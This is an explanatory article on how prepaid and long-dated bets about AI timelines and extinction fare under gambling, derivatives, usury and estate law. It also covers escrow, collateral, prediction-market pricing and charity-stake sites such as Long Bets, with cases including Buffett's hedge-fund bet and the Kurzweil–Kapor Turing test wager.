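Where wagers are void, the optimist in a prepaid bet is worse off than an ordinary bettor, who still has their own stake if their opponent doesn't pay. Ben gave Ana his $100 years ago. If she refuses to pay him $200 in 2030, he will want a court to order her to pay in full or, failing that, to return his $100.

| Law that applies | Can Ben sue for $200? | Can he at least recover his $100? |
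|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Yes, if they meant the bet to be binding | It is part of the $200 |
| California | Probably not | Perhaps, if he asks before the bet is decided |
| Virginia | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Germany | No | Perhaps, if the $100 was only an advance |
| France | No | Doubtful, unless Ana deceived him |
| Switzerland | No | Only if the bet couldn't take place or Ana acted improperly |

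Under the California cases discussed in *Gridley v. Dorn*, the parties to an illegal wager can recover their stakes from each other until the bet is decided, but not after the result is generally known. Ben would therefore have to sue before January 1, 2030, when Ana would not yet have missed a payment. If he became worried about AI in 2028, he might be able to call off the bet and take back his money, but if he waited and won, he might get nothing.

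Virginia's statute *Recovery of money or property lost in gaming* lets people who lose $5 or more at games sue within three months to get it back, but Ben didn't lose his money at a game. He could ask for it back under the general law against unjust enrichment, but a judge might not want to help either party to an illegal bet.

In Germany, Ben would argue that he never paid a betting debt, because there was nothing to pay until somebody had won. Engelmann and Kober's 1910 commentary on the code supports this argument, since it usually exempts advance payments that secure possible betting debts from the ban on recovery. French law is less clear. Its ban applies to the loser, and Ben has won, but he would still need another legal ground for his claim.

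Any of these routes would return only the original $100, not the $100 Ana promised to add. Someone making a prepaid bet outside Britain should probably assume that the law won't help them collect if the other person is unwilling to pay.

### When a bet might be a swap

American bettors also have to consider the law on derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The Commodity Exchange Act defines one type, the swap, to include a payment that depends on whether an event happens, if the event is associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Read literally, this could cover a private bet on economic growth, or even on extinction.

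If a bet counts as a swap, the Act requires the bettors to use a regulated exchange unless both are "eligible contract participants," which for an individual usually means having more than $10 million invested. Someone who lost a large growth bet could therefore argue that it was an unlawful swap and refuse to pay.

A court might well reject such a literal reading, because it would also turn an office bet on next month's inflation figure into a federal matter. But the limits of the definition are unsettled. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, withdrew an earlier proposal on event contracts in February 2026, partly because of litigation over what counts as a swap. An event contract pays out according to whether something happens, and trades on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. In the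 same month, the CFTC told a federal appeals court that it has exclusive jurisdiction over these markets, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026).

The CFTC's dispute is mainly with the states, which want to apply their gambling laws to the exchanges. If the CFTC wins by persuading judges to read "swap" broadly, exchanges will be safer from state law, but private bettors could find it harder to show that their bets aren't swaps.

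The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule published on June 12, concerns the contracts that registered exchanges can list, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). It therefore doesn't settle whether a court would enforce the bet. The rule it would replace bans contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Under the proposal, the CFTC would first ask whether a contract involves one of these and then whether it is contrary to the public interest, as Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains.

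A contract on US economic growth involves none of these activities, but one on an AI catastrophe might, depending on how the catastrophe was supposed to happen. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), the public had until July 27 to comment, a final rule would take effect after 60 days, and contracts already trading would not be exempt. An exchange could therefore have to remove a long-dated contract before anyone had won.

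### Writing, interest and usury

Most US states, including California and Virginia, require a signed document for a contract that nobody could complete within a year. A prepaid bet with repayment due in 2030 clearly needs one. The growth bet might not, because a sudden boom could have decided it within months. A forum post with both names on it, or an exchange of emails, is usually enough, since American law accepts electronic signatures. England does not require a signed document for bets.

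A California judge can refuse to enforce a wager, however well it is written. A written agreement is still worth having as a record, because after ten years both bettors may have forgotten the terms. Hirsch (2014), in *Formalizing Gratuitous And Contractual Transfers*, calls this the evidentiary function of legal formalities, and adds that formalities also make people think before they commit.

Ben could try to avoid gambling law by calling his prepayment a loan. When Colbourn offered to take money and repay double after five years, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that this might be an ordinary promissory note. Like Sumner, the reader pointed out that nobody would have to repay a loan either if humanity died out.

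The same reader warned that a loan would have its own problems, including usury law, which limits the interest a lender can charge. Doubling the money in five years requires 14.9% interest a year, before adding inflation. California generally limits unlicensed lenders to 10% on personal loans, and Virginia's general limit is 12%. Grilo's bet with Colbourn pays more than 20%. Britain has no general cap on interest between private individuals, so the country where the borrower lives matters here too.

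American courts usually don't apply usury law if the lender runs a real risk of losing the principal, unless the risk is a pretext for charging more. Ben can therefore defend the high return by saying that he might have lost the principal if humanity had gone extinct. But this argument makes the deal look like a bet again, so he would still have to deal with gambling law.

His own opinions could also count against him. An optimist who has written that AI extinction is absurd will find it hard to convince a judge that he took a serious risk of losing the bet. Ana could quote him and argue that he was just lending at 20%. He could answer that he was worried she wouldn't pay, but every lender takes that risk.

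### Bankruptcy and death

If Ana goes bankrupt before the due date, Ben can make a claim without waiting until 2030, because US bankruptcy law recognizes debts that aren't yet due and debts that depend on a future event. If determining the amount would delay the case, the judge estimates it. For a catastrophe bet, this would mean estimating the chance that humanity survives. If the judge put it at 90%, Ben's claim would be worth $180, less a discount for early payment. If Ana's other creditors were getting 10% of what they were owed, he would receive at most $18, and she would normally owe him nothing more.

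But he can claim even this only if the debt was enforceable. If the bet was void under state law, a bankruptcy court will disallow the claim and divide Ana's money among her other creditors. A court would be more likely to enforce a bet made under English law with an opponent whose assets are in England.

Caplan's 2017 bet is supposed to bind Yudkowsky's main heir if Yudkowsky dies, but two people can't normally make a third liable for a debt without that person's agreement. Caplan's claim would instead be against the estate, before the heirs received their shares. In California, creditors usually have to file such claims within about four months of the executor's appointment, and generally can't sue more than a year after the death. Both deadlines apply even to debts that aren't due yet.

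If Yudkowsky died in 2027, Caplan would therefore have to make his claim while the bet was still undecided. He would first have to learn of the death and then explain the debt to an executor who might never have heard of it. Heirs can also raise the same defenses as the person they inherit from. In the French case, the casino's customer died in October 2020 while the case was still before the courts, and his heirs took it over and won.

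A bettor can prevent some of this by telling a spouse or likely executor about the bet and keeping the terms with their will. This won't make an unenforceable bet enforceable, but it lets an honest heir know there is a debt to pay.

### The conditional gift deed

In March 2025, Colbourn and a forum user named bruce tried to solve the legal problem by making the repayment a gift. As bruce explains in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. Colbourn promised to pay bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive then.

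The total of $7,500 is one and a half times the donation, whereas Grilo gets back twice what he paid. But bruce gets much of the money sooner, so their returns are about the same, roughly 21% a year after inflation.

The arrangement is also safer than Grilo's in one respect. Once Colbourn makes the first payment, bruce will have recovered 62.5% of the donation, leaving $1,875 at risk before interest. If Colbourn misses that payment, bruce finds out a year and a half before the second is due, a warning that a single due date wouldn't provide.

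A promise to make a gift isn't normally binding. As Hirsch explains, a gift is traditionally complete in law when the giver hands it over, and Colbourn was promising to hand over money later. In England, a giver can make such a promise binding with a deed, which is a document that states it is a deed and is signed in front of a witness. The main weakness of an informal bet in Britain is that someone can argue that nobody intended legal consequences, and a deed makes that hard to argue. A deed also gives the creditor 12 years after a missed payment to sue, compared with six for an ordinary contract.

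In much of the United States, a deed would add less. California, for example, has abolished the distinction between sealed and unsealed documents, so calling a promise a deed doesn't make it binding. A judge might also look past the name and treat the deed as a bet, as with Walsh's scientific experiment. Colbourn made his promise in return for a donation, and whether he has to pay depends on an uncertain event. One forum reader who wanted to make the same deal called it a "donation trade" and said it didn't really feel like a wager.

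This argument has some merit because the $5,000 went permanently to PauseAI US, so there was no pot for the winner to take. But bruce still gave up $5,000 for a chance at $7,500, which is close to Virginia's definition of a bet. The Swiss rule on promissory notes and the French decision on settlements also suggest that a new document won't make a promise enforceable if a judge decides it is based on a bet.

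In the forum post, bruce describes the template as the easiest option to obtain, not the one most likely to stand up in court, and says it is no guarantee. The actual agreement used slightly different wording.

Colbourn's first payment was due in July 2026, and there is no clear public confirmation that he made it. He could have paid bruce or a charity without announcing it, so the lack of confirmation isn't evidence of a default.

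## Collateral, escrow and exchanges

If Colbourn did miss that payment, bruce can complain in public and perhaps sue. Bettors who want a firmer guarantee have to arrange it before anyone has lost. A third party can hold both stakes in escrow until there is a winner. A debtor can pledge collateral, such as a house, that the creditor can take if the debt goes unpaid. Or the two sides can trade on an exchange, which collects the stakes in advance so that it doesn't have to pursue the loser for payment.

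### What escrow costs

Escrow suits a timeline bet because both bettors expect to be around to collect, but they can't invest the money while it is held. At 5% a year, $10,000 grows to $14,071 in seven years, so a bettor who leaves it in escrow that long without interest gives up $4,071.

The cost is highest for whoever stakes more. Suppose Ana stakes $10,000 against Ben's $40,000, the same sums as MacAskill and Moll, for seven years. Ben gives up $16,284 in returns for a chance to win $10,000. He would do better to buy shares, even if he knew he would win the bet.

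In general, say a bettor stakes *a* to win *b* after *T* years, could earn *r* a year elsewhere, and gets *i* a year on money in escrow. The bettor breaks even if their probability of winning is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × ((1 + *r*)/(1 + *i*))ᵀ.

The first part is the bet's ordinary implied probability, and the second is the markup for locking up the money. If escrow pays no interest, Ana needs a 28% chance of winning instead of 20%, and Ben needs 113%, which is impossible. If the escrow agent buys inflation-protected government bonds at 2.92%, and the 5% is also a return after inflation, Ana needs 23% and Ben needs 92%, so two people who disagree strongly could both accept the bet.

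The bettors could also tell the escrow agent to buy the same fund of shares they would have bought themselves. This removes the markup, apart from fees, but neither bettor can withdraw the money in an emergency.

Without interest, escrow is worth it to Ana only if she thinks Ben is more than 36% likely to default on an unsecured promise. The growth bettors, who decided against escrow, presumably consider default less likely than that.

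A deposit doesn't have to cover the whole stake. In the earlier example, Ana's reputation gave her reason to pay a debt of up to $13,900. If she might owe $20,000, a deposit of $6,100 would cover the rest. The escrow agent must be in business when the bet ends. Given *Hampden v. Walsh*, the terms should also stop either bettor from withdrawing money on their own.

Escrow removes the pessimist's reason for making a catastrophe bet, because the pessimist can't spend the prepayment. One reader told Colbourn that donating to PauseAI himself would be better than locking up twice as much money, which he expected never to get back, so that someone else would donate.

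### The house in Manchester

Before his bet with Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on X to take up to $250,000 and repay double in five years, but had found only one taker, for about $30. The hard part was guaranteeing payment, because he kept nearly everything invested and rarely held much cash. If AI didn't cause major upheaval, he expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027. At the low end of that range, repaying double on $250,000 would take everything he had.

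Colbourn's most promising collateral was his house in Manchester, which a company rented out for him on Airbnb while he lived elsewhere. A reader suggested treating the bet as a promissory note backed by a mortgage on the house. The note would require Colbourn to make a single payment after five years and would not mention extinction.

Colbourn had heard that a contract pledging the house probably wouldn't be enforceable. That may be too pessimistic for England, where winners have been able to sue over bets since 2007. But a mortgage has to follow strict formalities, so that the owner understands the risk and later lenders know that somebody else has first claim on the house. Mortgage lending is also heavily regulated, so both sides would need legal advice.

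The same reader warned that forcing the sale of someone's main home is hard in many places. A creditor might have to wait until the owner chose to sell, and then collect only what was left after earlier lenders had taken their share. Colbourn's house is an easier case because he doesn't live there and had no long-term tenants. A lender would still need to know its value and whether it already has a mortgage.

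A house is good collateral for a pessimist because she can keep using it. Suppose Ana expects the world to end in 2029. Her house is worth a few years of shelter or rent to her, plus whatever it would sell for in 2030 if she turned out to be wrong. Ben's mortgage gives him a claim only on the sale price, which she doesn't expect to receive anyway. She can spend his $100 now and keep living at home. If she pledged her savings instead, she couldn't spend them, which is the main thing a pessimist wants to do with savings.

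She gives up the chance to sell the house or borrow more against it. If a bank would lend to her at 6% on the same security, she should borrow from the bank instead. The arrangement makes most sense for someone like Colbourn, who owns property but has no steady income to show a bank.

Collateral should also get the pessimist better terms. Suppose Ben could turn $100 into $128 in five years by investing it. If he thinks there is a 25% chance that Ana won't repay him, he needs her to promise $170 in return for $100 now. If a mortgage reduces that chance to 5%, he needs only $134. The mortgage would save Ana about $90,000 on a $250,000 prepayment, which is easily enough to pay a lawyer, but it would save Colbourn only about $90 on Caplan's $250.

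### Cryptocurrency as collateral

Colbourn's crypto loan, at about 10% interest, came from Aave, an automated lending service. The borrower deposits coins worth more than the loan into a smart contract, a program that holds them and carries out fixed rules. If the coins' price falls too far, the rules allow a forced sale to repay the lender, so nobody has to check the borrower's income or go to court.

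A bet could work the same way. The program could pay Ben on January 1, 2030 without checking whether humanity had survived, just as the promissory note wouldn't mention extinction. But cryptocurrency prices are so volatile that the deposit would have to be much larger than the debt. To secure a $20,000 debt against a 75% fall in price, Colbourn would need to deposit $80,000 of coins. He would still benefit if they rose in value, but he couldn't sell them to pay for anything else. Colbourn raised this problem himself and added that both sides would have to trust the program.

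Cryptocurrency collateral suits Ben better than Ana. He can collect automatically, but she has to tie up several times what she owes in an asset that, unlike a house, she can't live in.

### Srinivasan's million-dollar bet

A bet can also be about an event that would destroy the value of the money at stake. On March 16, 2023, after several American banks failed, a pseudonymous Twitter user, James Medlock, offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. The offer was a joke, as the blogger Noah Smith explains in *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars*, because if Medlock lost, the million dollars he owed wouldn't be worth much.

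Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, took the offer seriously. Under his terms, as reproduced in Flux, Medlock would buy one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, and Srinivasan would put up $1 million, which he described as odds of about 40 to 1. The bet would last 90 days. Srinivasan would win if the price of a bitcoin reached $1 million, so, as Quartz points out, the bet didn't technically depend on inflation.

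According to BitDegree, if bitcoin's price hadn't reached $1 million by June 17, Medlock would get his bitcoin back along with $1 million in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth a dollar. If it had, Srinivasan would keep both. This fixed the flaw in Medlock's joke, because Srinivasan would win a bitcoin if the dollar collapsed and Medlock would win dollars if it didn't, so whoever was right would win something he expected to be valuable.

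People betting on AI could use this idea too. Someone who expects AGI to make cash worthless but shares in AI companies valuable could ask for their winnings in shares. Payment in shares doesn't help with bets on extinction.

Srinivasan also wanted a custodian "who will still be there to settle this" after a dollar collapse, and asked whether anyone knew how to arrange one. An ordinary bank would have been a poor choice because he was betting that the banking system was about to fail. A bet on an AI-driven financial crash has the same problem.

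The bet was a terrible way to profit from a dollar collapse. Srinivasan's $1 million would have bought about 38 bitcoins, which would have been worth $38 million if the price had reached $1 million. Winning the bet would have left him with only his original $1 million and one bitcoin.

Srinivasan settled on May 2, 45 days early. The Block reported that he paid Medlock $500,000 and split another $1 million between the charity GiveDirectly and Chaincode Labs, a bitcoin research center. The Daily Hodl (2023) quotes him as saying, "I burned a million to tell you they're printing trillions," and reports that bitcoin was trading at $28,614. At that price, his 38 bitcoins would have been worth about $1.1 million.

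Srinivasan honored a large debt to a near-stranger and paid more than he had bet. But he had wanted publicity, which defaulting would have ruined, and the bet lasted less than seven weeks. It would be risky to expect the same from someone who had promised $1 million ten years earlier and no longer wanted the attention.

### How exchanges hold the stakes

Polymarket traders don't have to trust one another, because a smart contract holds the money. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* explains that the contract takes $1 and creates a Yes token and a No token. After the event, the winning token pays $1 and the other pays nothing. Someone who buys Yes for 40 cents doesn't need to know who holds the matching No.

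Traders can also leave early. If good news about AI raises the price of that Yes token to 70 cents, its owner can sell it for a 30-cent profit. In a private bet, both sides have to agree to end it early, as Srinivasan and Medlock did.

The exchange could still fail or decide the outcome wrongly. Some stakes may also soon include borrowed money. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi asked the CFTC in September to let it lend to customers for some trades, though not for contracts on sports or culture. If the regulator agrees, Kalshi will take on the risk that customers who lose can't repay their loans.

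### Contracts on extinction

Even if an exchange holds all the money at stake, it can be useless to someone betting on human extinction. A token that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity can never pay anyone. Its owner can profit only by reselling it, and the last owner gets nothing. If all traders thought this through, they would pay nothing for the token, however likely they thought extinction was.

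Ana can't use an exchange to make a prepaid bet either. She wants cash now and a debt later, but to create a No token to sell, she has to lock up $1, which also gives her a Yes token. If she sells the No for 93 cents, she has spent 7 cents on a Yes token that will be worthless to her even if she is right.

People trade on extinction at Manifold, a site that uses play money called mana. In September 2024 its traders put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 7%, according to prices listed beside the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The same list showed 12% for nearly the same question in a market due to be canceled in 2027. If canceling returns everyone's stakes, nobody can win or lose mana by holding a position until then, so that market is closer to an opinion poll than a bet. This may explain the gap, but so may a difference in who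 traded in each market.

In a LessWrong post, Scrooge McDuck, a user who has created other AI risk markets, writes that Manifold's extinction markets in general trade more like polls. Even people who buy No can earn more per year elsewhere. At the 2024 price, someone certain of survival could buy No for 93 mana and receive 100 in 2030, a return of about 1.4% a year. A longer market, on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, stood at 14% with 814 traders in June 2026, according to Accrue. Betting on survival at that price earns about 0.2% a year, and people who are middle-aged now are unlikely to live long enough to collect.

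The 7% and 14% figures therefore roughly reflect the views that some Manifold users will back with play money, at prices other users don't find worth correcting, rather than a market estimate of the risk.

### Why distant events look uncertain

The same thing happens with real money, even when both sides can collect. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents to bet that Jesus Christ would not return that year. Someone who put $1,000 into that bet would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. As Gebele and Matthes (2026) explain in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, the price therefore doesn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

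The table shows how high the price of Yes must be for buying No to be worthwhile to a trader who is certain that the event won't happen and can earn 5% a year elsewhere. The last column assumes that the exchange pays 3.5% a year on the value of the position.

| Time until the contract pays | No interest | 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 years | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 38.6% | 13.4% |
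| 73 years | 97.2% | 65.0% |

A price of 13% on a three-year contract could mean that traders think the event has a real chance of happening, or only that those who think it's impossible don't want to tie up their money for three years to bet against it.

Gebele and Matthes estimated the return traders require for waiting to be paid, using Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week. The average was between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the method. Near-certain contracts tend to look more underpriced the longer they have left to run, and correcting for this required return removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern.

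Waiting can also distort prices when the outcome is uncertain. Page and Clemen (2013) were the first to include time in a model of prediction market prices. In more than 500,000 trades across 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange, they found that prices for distant events were too low when the event was likely and too high when it was unlikely.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes one explanation for why prices in long-running markets drift toward 50%, from an earlier model by Werner Antweiler. When a contract trades at around 20 cents, betting on the event ties up about 20 cents and betting against it ties up about 80. If the price is two cents too low, buying Yes at 18 cents returns 11.1% on average. If it is two cents too high, betting against the event returns only about 2.5%, too little to justify tying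 up money for several years. Low prices therefore drift up, and high prices drift down for the same reason.

On this account, when a contract on AGI resolves many years from now, a low price probably overstates the probability and a high price probably understates it. Anyone who used exchange prices to set the odds of a private bet would carry over the same error.

### Interest on positions

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' money while they wait. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions in October 2024. By December 2026 the rate was 3.5%, and Kalshi can change it at any time. Only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 receive the interest.

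Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected markets, and it too can change the rate at any time. In March 2026 those markets covered elections, a possible ceasefire in Ukraine and whether various leaders would leave office, but none was about AI.

Maresca tested how interest affects simulated markets with AI models as traders. The models received information about an event whose true probability Maresca knew, and could put their money in the market or invest it elsewhere. Maresca ran each of the four versions of the simulation 100 times.

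| Time until payment | Interest | Average error in final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait drove away most of the money but made prices only 0.72 percentage points less accurate. Interest removed about 83% of that loss. Page and Clemen found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in real markets with more than 100 days to run. Real traders also know less about distant events, so waiting may not explain all of those errors. But a two-year wait may deter AI traders less than people, and two years is short for a bet on AI.

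Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if paying interest helps, though the two exchanges differ in many other ways. They also warn that Polymarket's practice of paying interest only in some markets could backfire. A trader can earn the 4% with little risk by holding both Yes and No in one of those markets, which makes markets that pay no interest less attractive.

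Austin from Manifold wrote in a 2022 comment on *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* that Manifold had introduced loans to make long-term positions less costly to hold. A trader who bets on survival until 2030 can borrow mana, which frees some of the stake for use elsewhere in the meantime.

Interest on a bet doesn't fully make up for the returns that traditional investments would earn over ten years. Interactive Brokers pays interest on its event contracts at half a percentage point below the US central bank's main short-term rate. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) calculates that a trader there would need an advantage of about 20% over ten years to match traditional investments.

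Exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value rather than its purchase price. If Ana buys $10,000 of contracts on AGI by 2036 at 50 cents each and the price drops to 25 cents, she earns interest on only $5,000, even if she eventually wins. An escrow account would have paid interest on the full $10,000.

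## Stakes that go to charity

An escrow agent eventually pays one of the bettors. Some bettors instead arrange for the money to go to a charity that the winner chooses, so neither can profit. The best-known place to make such a bet is Long Bets, a website opened in 2002 and run by the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. Kevin Kelly, one of the site's two founders, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) that the money goes to charities "to avoid laws against wagering."

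Both bettors donate their stakes when they make the bet, so the loser has already paid and it doesn't matter if the courts won't enforce gambling debts. A loser would also find it harder to reclaim a stake than Hampden did, because money given to Long Bets becomes the foundation's property.

For the same reason, the winner has to trust the foundation. Long Bets warns in its rules that the foundation cannot legally guarantee the winner's charity will get the money, though it has a strong motive to pay because the public is watching. Bettors also sign an agreement meant to protect the foundation in "a nation that outlaws private gambling." Two people who promise each other that the loser will donate have no such agreement. They could argue that they aren't gambling because they have nothing to win, but they can't be sure a judge in Virginia or California would agree.

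Donating the stakes also changes how the bet is taxed. In an ordinary American bet, the winner owes income tax on the winnings, and the loser can deduct the loss only from other gambling winnings. On Long Bets, both sides can deduct their stakes as soon as they pay, years before anyone knows which charity will benefit. If Ana pays tax at 24% and can deduct her whole donation, a $1,000 stake costs her $760 whether she wins or loses.

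### The rules of Long Bets

The process starts when somebody pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name. The subject must matter to society or science, and the predictor has to explain why it is important and why they expect to be right. Anyone can challenge the prediction with an argument of their own. The bet is made only when the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on the stakes and the foundation approves.

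Each side then pays at least $200, with the predictor's $50 fee counting toward the stake. The odds are always even. A bet must last at least two years but has no maximum length or stake. The foundation invests the money in a portfolio called the Farsight Fund, keeps half of the growth to pay for the site, and gives the other half to the winning charity.

If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. Settling a bet can take time. A $400 bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker on a biological disaster ended in 2020 but was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it.

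A winner who is still alive can switch to a different charity. If the winner has died and the original charity has closed or changed radically, the foundation can choose the charity closest to the winner's intention.

These rules address several ways a private bet can fail. The loser can't refuse to pay, neither side's heirs owe anything, and the foundation keeps a public record in case the bettors forget. The foundation also gets the same share of the growth whoever wins, so it has no financial reason to favor either side. The bettors still have to trust that one small nonprofit will survive, invest the money sensibly and judge fairly, possibly for decades.

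### Buffett against the hedge funds

The largest bet on the site began with an offer Warren Buffett made in May 2006 at the annual meeting of Berkshire Hathaway, which he then ran. He offered to bet anyone $1 million that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat any ten hedge funds they chose over ten years, after fees. When nobody accepted, he said he must be right.

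In July 2007 Ted Seides wrote to accept some version of the bet. Seides was a principal of Protégé Partners, a New York firm that invested its clients' money in hedge funds. Seides and Buffett negotiated on and off for months (Loomis 2008, *Buffett's big bet*). They replaced the ten hedge funds with five "funds of funds," each of which spreads its clients' money over many hedge funds and charges its own fees on top of the hedge funds' fees.

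Seides suggested a stake of $100,000, Buffett's annual salary. Buffett was 77 and wanted at least $500,000 to make up for the complications a ten-year bet might cause his estate. The firm then took over the bet from Seides.

Each side paid $318,250 for US Treasury bonds that would be worth $500,000 at the end of 2017. If Buffett won, the full $1 million would go to Girls Inc. of Omaha, a charity whose board included his daughter. If Protégé won, it would go to Absolute Return for Kids in London. Each side also gave the Long Now Foundation $20,000 instead of sharing the investment growth with it.

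Buffett put his chance of winning at 60%, and Protégé put its own at 85%. By Buffett's estimate, the expected payout to Girls Inc. was $600,000. If he had instead invested his $318,250 stake in shares at 7% a year and donated the proceeds after ten years, the charity would have received about $626,000. The bet was therefore no better than investing the money as a way to raise funds. But The 7 Circles' *Warren Buffett's Annual Letters* notes that Buffett also wanted to publicize his belief that a cheap index fund would beat most professional investors. The bet publicized it very well.

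By November 2012 the bonds had risen to 95.7% of their final value, so keeping them for five more years would have earned only 0.88% a year. The two sides agreed to sell them and buy 11,200 class B shares in Berkshire, which Buffett underwrote. Their value grew by roughly 18% a year, and Girls Inc. received $2,222,279 instead of $1 million. Buffett describes this in a letter to shareholders, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* (2017, later updated).

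Gwern concluded that Long Bets never held the money, whereas Loomis had reported that the foundation owned the bonds. In either case, the bettors chose the investments. They were able to move the money out of bonds only because they were still on good terms after five years. If they had fallen out, it might have stayed in bonds that paid almost nothing.

Protégé was ahead in the early years, during the financial crisis, but Buffett took the lead in the fifth. *Berkshire's Buffett adds to his lead in $1 million bet* (Loomis, 2015) reported that the index fund was up 63.5% after seven years. Seides conceded in May 2017, seven months early. The Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet* gives the final returns as 7.1% a year for the index fund and 2.2% for Protégé's funds. The 7.1% may cover only the first nine years, because it matches the 85.4% total gain Buffett had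 reported by early 2017.

### What a donor gives up

Most bettors on the site can't negotiate terms like Buffett's, and Gwern calculated what the standard rules would cost them. Someone who bets $1,000 could instead invest it and donate the proceeds later. A winning bet doubles the money, but it grows more slowly in the meantime. If shares return 7% a year and the charity's part of the Farsight Fund grows at 3%, a bettor whose probability of winning is *p* raises more for charity by betting for *T* years only if

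2*p*(1.03)ᵀ > (1.07)ᵀ.

Gwern guessed the 3% and thought it optimistic. Jeff Kaufman made a more favorable assumption in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), where the fund earns 7% and the foundation takes its half of the growth at the end. The table shows how sure a bettor has to be under each assumption, and if the charity gets no growth. It counts money that goes to the other side's charity as worthless.

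| Length of bet | Kaufman's assumption | 3% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 66% | 73% | 98% |
| 18 years | 77% | 99% | Impossible |
| 30 years | 88% | Impossible | Impossible |

On Gwern's figures, a bet longer than about 18 years is a poor way to raise money through the site, even for someone certain to win. On Kaufman's assumption there is no such limit, unless the foundation takes its half of the growth every year, in which case the limit is about 21 years. How the foundation invests therefore matters a great deal for long bets. When Gwern asked about the fund's performance, Long Bets replied that it planned to publish a review at the end of 2017.

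Gwern also objected to the even odds. Someone who thinks an event is 40% likely can bet against someone who says 60%, but someone who is certain of it can't bet against someone who says 50%, even though the second pair disagrees more. Even odds also mean that a bettor can at most double their money, however foolish the opponent's prediction.

The other problem was getting people to bet. A predictor pays $50 to publish but doesn't have to deposit a stake, so they can ignore challengers, argue over details or delay. Gwern set aside $1,200 and in April and May 2017 challenged four people who had made predictions for 2020. One had predicted technology for teleporting objects such as books, and another that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace. The only one who showed interest had made a prediction about the Turkish president, and he wanted to negotiate new terms. Few or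 none of Gwern's challenges became bets.

By then the site had registered 29 bets in 15 years, and Buffett's bet accounted for all but about $42,000 of the money outstanding. Gwern suggested that the foundation either close Long Bets or improve it by allowing other odds, investing in a global share index and making predictors deposit their stakes.

The programmer who built the site told Kaufman that nobody uses it to maximize donations, and that the point is to test ideas in public. This is a fair reply to the calculations, and Buffett's bet is a good example of such a test. But it doesn't answer Gwern's complaint about inactivity, because a public test needs two willing participants.

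### Kurzweil, Kapor and the Turing test

The site's first bet is also its best-known one on AI. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The stakes are $20,000, according to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002). The winner cannot keep the money, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, co-founded by Kapor, if he wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation, which Kurzweil helped create, if Kurzweil wins.

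Kapor argued that people learn mostly from having bodies and experiences, and that much of this knowledge never gets written down. He thought a computer that learned by reading would lack it, and that a smart judge would notice. Kurzweil expected scientists to work out how the brain operates, perhaps by sending scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries, and then recreate it in a machine. Language models instead learned to converse mainly from huge amounts of text. Kurzweil's date now looks much better than his account of how machines would learn to converse, and Kapor seems to have underestimated how much a machine could learn by reading.

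The test is much stricter than most other Turing tests. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure.

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to do so, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.
2. The committee picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete against. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total.
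3. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A session consists of at least three such trials. Anyone who calls a session before the last one has to pay for it, and the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions. The last session is due in 2029, when both men will be about 80. If either is unavailable, the foundation will appoint someone who represents his views as closely as possible, which two individuals betting privately could not easily arrange.

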